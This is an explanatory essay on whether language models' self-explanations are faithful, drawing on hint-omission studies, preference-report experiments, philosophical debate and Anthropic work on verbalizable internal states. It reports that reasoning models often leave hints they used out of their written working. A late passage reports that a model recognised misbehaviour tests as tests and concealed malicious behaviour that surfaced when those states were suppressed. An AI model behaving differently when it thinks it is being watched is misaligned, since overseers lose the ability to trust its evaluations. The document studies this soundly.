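Tracing how a model does a single sum takes a lot of work, so other researchers test models' explanations without looking inside the model. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written working mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

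These omissions are stronger evidence of unstated reasons than the shoppers' failure to mention the position of the stockings. Position could hardly have been anyone's reason for choosing a pair, but a professor's opinion does count in favour of an answer, so if the models had reasons at all, the hint was probably one of them.

However, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that studies of this kind measure what models mention spontaneously. A model might omit the hint from its working but still cite it if asked what influenced its answer, just as Ana might tell her colleague about the notice board and mention her former friend only when the colleague asks about him.

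### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett and colleagues tested what models *can* report by giving them preferences that nobody could guess. They trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each character preferred the option with the higher weighted total, a rule that some of Morris and colleagues' participants also used. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

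Each model then made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights it was using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so the models could not infer the weights from their choices.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half and on 100 new characters. The models had learned no weights for the new characters, so they had to infer, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

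| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations between reported weights and the weights that guided a model's choices. In the first row, the reports come from the original model and the choices from the trained one, which shows how well a model could do by guessing. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. So the models were often wrong about individual attributes, even after practice, but they did far better than guessing. Plunkett and colleagues compare the later figures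 with the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they had practised on correct answers.

The maze agent would have said that it was exploring regardless of whether curiosity or habit had led it to the cue. GPT-4o's reports depended on which weights it had learned, so unlike the maze agent's answers, they were sensitive to causes.

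Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices could have taught the models, as a side effect, to give matching reports, without the reports drawing on whatever guides the choices. The choices and reports would then agree only because they came from the same training. One way to test this would be to alter the preference inside the model without retraining it and see whether both its choices and its reports change.

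The results for the new characters are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model can use what it knows of *Les Misérables* both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to say what he would care about. Anyone who had read the novel might guess the same weights. Nisbett and Wilson raised this worry about people who explain their choices with a plausible general theory. It doesn't apply to Macbeth, because his preferences about ceilings were random.

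### What Sarkar and Choi count as an explanation

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's answer to "why?" is not really an explanation. He means a "mechanismal" explanation, which represents facts about how the model produced its output, such as which training data or internal activity was involved. When someone asks a model to explain an output, it only predicts more tokens. Sarkar holds that it has no access to the process behind its earlier output, so its answer cannot reflect that process, "accurately or otherwise". He calls such answers "exoplanations" because they come from outside the thing they are supposed to explain.

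He adds that asking for an explanation along with the answer may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but that the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, responds to the charge that language models cannot explain themselves, without naming Sarkar. According to Choi, people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than an account of the internal events that led to the words. A language model can give such reasons, and Choi counts them as correct if they fit the structure of the subject. People explain themselves in the same way, without reporting neural activity.

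Sarkar accepts part of this. He agrees that people's explanations of behaviour rarely mention neurology and usually serve their purpose anyway. He also thinks exoplanations can help users evaluate an output, provided the system warns them that it is not explaining its own behaviour.

On Sarkar's account, Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 doesn't explain its output. By Choi's standard, the claim is a correct explanation, because carrying the 1 does lead to 95. But by that standard the minister's appeal to child obesity would also be correct, since it makes sense of the tax on sugary drinks, even though it isn't why he passed it. Choi leaves out Davidson's requirement that the agent acted because of the reason given. The comparison with neurons doesn't help, since we can fault the minister's explanation without expecting him to describe his brain.

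Sarkar's standard, by contrast, is too strict. "She went left because he was on the right" can identify which of two considerations led Ana to go left, even though it describes no mechanism. An explanation of this kind is faithful if it names the consideration that made the difference, even if it doesn't trace how.

Sarkar's argument that models can't give faithful explanations is also too quick. A model uses the same weights to explain an answer as it used to produce it, so whatever inclined it towards the answer can also affect the explanation. This is a natural explanation of how GPT-4o could report preferences in a new conversation. Within one conversation, a model also draws on the internal states it computed for earlier words, not only on the words themselves. But Sarkar is right that a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee that any of this has happened, so researchers have to establish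 it case by case.

### Finding words for internal states

To check whether a language model states the reasons for its outputs, researchers need a way to describe what happens inside it. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that they interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, desiring that it be so, or having some degree of confidence that it is. Chalmers challenges researchers to achieve "thought logging", which means building something that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

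A log of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition might read "believes that the sum is near 92" and "believes that the sum ends in 5". This would be more informative than a list of features, because a feature labelled "near 92" doesn't show whether the model accepts that the sum is near 92, is merely considering it, or is using the number for something else.

But the log would be a researcher's description, and a researcher's ability to put a state into words does not show that the model acts in the light of it. The feature for 6 plus 9 responds in astronomical tables and journal citations as well as in plain sums, so the model uses it much more widely than the visual system uses its measure of binocular disparity. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described a different method. The feature seems to have some of the integration that Stich expected of beliefs, but not the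 access. A useful log would have to mark which entries the model could report and use in other reasoning, because listing them all as beliefs would hide this difference.

In "We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and recommend coining new words for those concepts. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

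A model that acted on considerations nobody could ever put into words would be a counterexample to the expressibility claim. Hewitt and colleagues criticise only our present vocabulary. They recommend coining words for the concepts it lacks, which suggests they think words could capture those concepts. McDowell gave a similar answer about shades of red that have no name, and "the 6-plus-9 feature" is a small example of a coinage that already works.

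Being able to control a model with a new word doesn't reveal its reasons. A sergeant can teach recruits a new command to turn around without learning why any of them turned around before.

### States that a model is ready to put into words

A third approach looks for the internal states that a model itself could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) introduced this work with a comparison to the human brain. People can describe and control some of what their brains are doing and use it in deliberate reasoning, but they can't do this with the processing that adjusts their posture. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), looks for a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models. Most of its experiments use Sonnet 4.5, and some use other models up to Opus 4.6. The paper takes no position on whether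 the models experience anything.

The method starts from an internal state *h* at one of the layers through which the model processes text. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to *h* would alter the final layer, from which the model selects its words, both at that point in the text and later on. They then average over a thousand passages:

J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in *h*)

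Because *h* is a long list of numbers, J is a table with an entry for each pair made up of a number from each layer. Multiplying J by a state estimates that state's typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual procedure for choosing words then converts this estimate into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many passages identifies the words the model is generally primed to output when a state is present, whether or not it is about to output them.

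In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The list included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

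Other experiments distinguished what the model was ready to put into words from what it used. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with line breaks in the right places, which required keeping track of line length. Numbers appeared in the lists only after the researchers asked about the length.

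| Information | Task | Was the word ready? | Did swapping it change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the passage | Name the language or an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Language of the passage | Continue the passage or notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| Length of a line | State the length or the first letter of the number | Yes | Yes |
| Length of a line | Break the line in the right place | No | No |

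A researcher can easily describe the relevant information in every row, but only the first and third rows show the model relying on a state it was ready to put into words.

Suppose the model explained that it had continued in Spanish because the passage was in Spanish. This would be true, since the passage's language did affect what it wrote. But the explanation would depend on a state that did not affect the continuation, because the swap would make the model answer "French" while still writing in Spanish. The curious maze agent's explanation was similarly true but did not depend on what had caused its behaviour.

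Line lengths are more like the pupils in Hess's photographs. Stich thought that asking viewers about the pupils would prompt them to form a new belief. The researchers observed something similar in Sonnet 4.5. The model used the line length to break its lines without having a number ready to report, and asking about the length then made one available.

The paper also suggests why access and integration might go together, which Stich suspected but did not explain. The researchers divided the model's representations of various concepts into the part their method picks out, which typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. In two-step questions like the one about the spider, swapping the equivalent of the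 first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when the researchers kept the change from spreading to the first part. Reporting a concept and reasoning with it therefore seem to rely on the same small set of states. These are a company's findings about its own models, but if Sarkar's argument were right, we would expect the models' reports to have no such connection to their workings.

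Another experiment challenges his argument more directly. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. When they added the representation of "lightning" to its internal states while it read their message, it reported lightning at the appropriate point in its reply. They tested many concepts, and the model named the planted one in most trials. The word was not in the text, so the model must have drawn on an earlier internal state.

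### From a word to a reason

The word "spider" alone doesn't express a reason, because it doesn't express that the animal in the question is a spider or that this counts in favour of answering 8. This is partly why Chalmers wants propositions. The method also misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its developers regard it as an approximation. Still, the model answered 8 when the state represented a spider and 6 when it represented an ant. If taking a consideration to favour an action consists in how one responds to it, this state is a much better candidate for a reason than the feature for 6 plus 9. To test whether the model also recognises the reason, researchers could swap spider for ant in the state and then ask the model to explain its answer. If it replied that ants have six legs, its explanation would have changed with the state that produced the answer.

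A model's account of its own arithmetic can be right in outline and wrong in detail. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the lists in that order, and further interventions confirmed that the model used them in the same order. It would therefore be right to say that it had added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7. But it might be wrong about how it had added 4 and 17, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was about carrying the 1.

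Written steps can also do some of the reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest reportable states at each point in the text, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at questions that needed several unspoken steps, but could still classify sentiment and pick out answers from a passage. It coped better with mathematical word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The written steps seem to have replaced work it would otherwise have done internally. This is compatible with the finding that models often leave out a hint, because written steps can help produce an answer without mentioning everything that contributed to it.

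Some unmentioned states look very much like reasons. In tests of whether a model would misbehave, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lists, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Suppressing these states could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. A person could also act on the thought "this is only a test" without mentioning it. Anyone who relied on the model's output alone could easily have mistaken its good behaviour for honesty.

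Anthropic's researchers also tested whether changing what a model says would change how it behaves. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations even when nobody interrupted, and suppressing the internal states associated with those principles largely removed the improvement. This is close to Velleman's idea that people do what they can make sense of, and to Cushman's idea that people can benefit from adopting reasons they did not originally act on. If someone asked this model why it had been honest, it might well give a true answer, although the researchers had taught it that answer before it behaved honestly.
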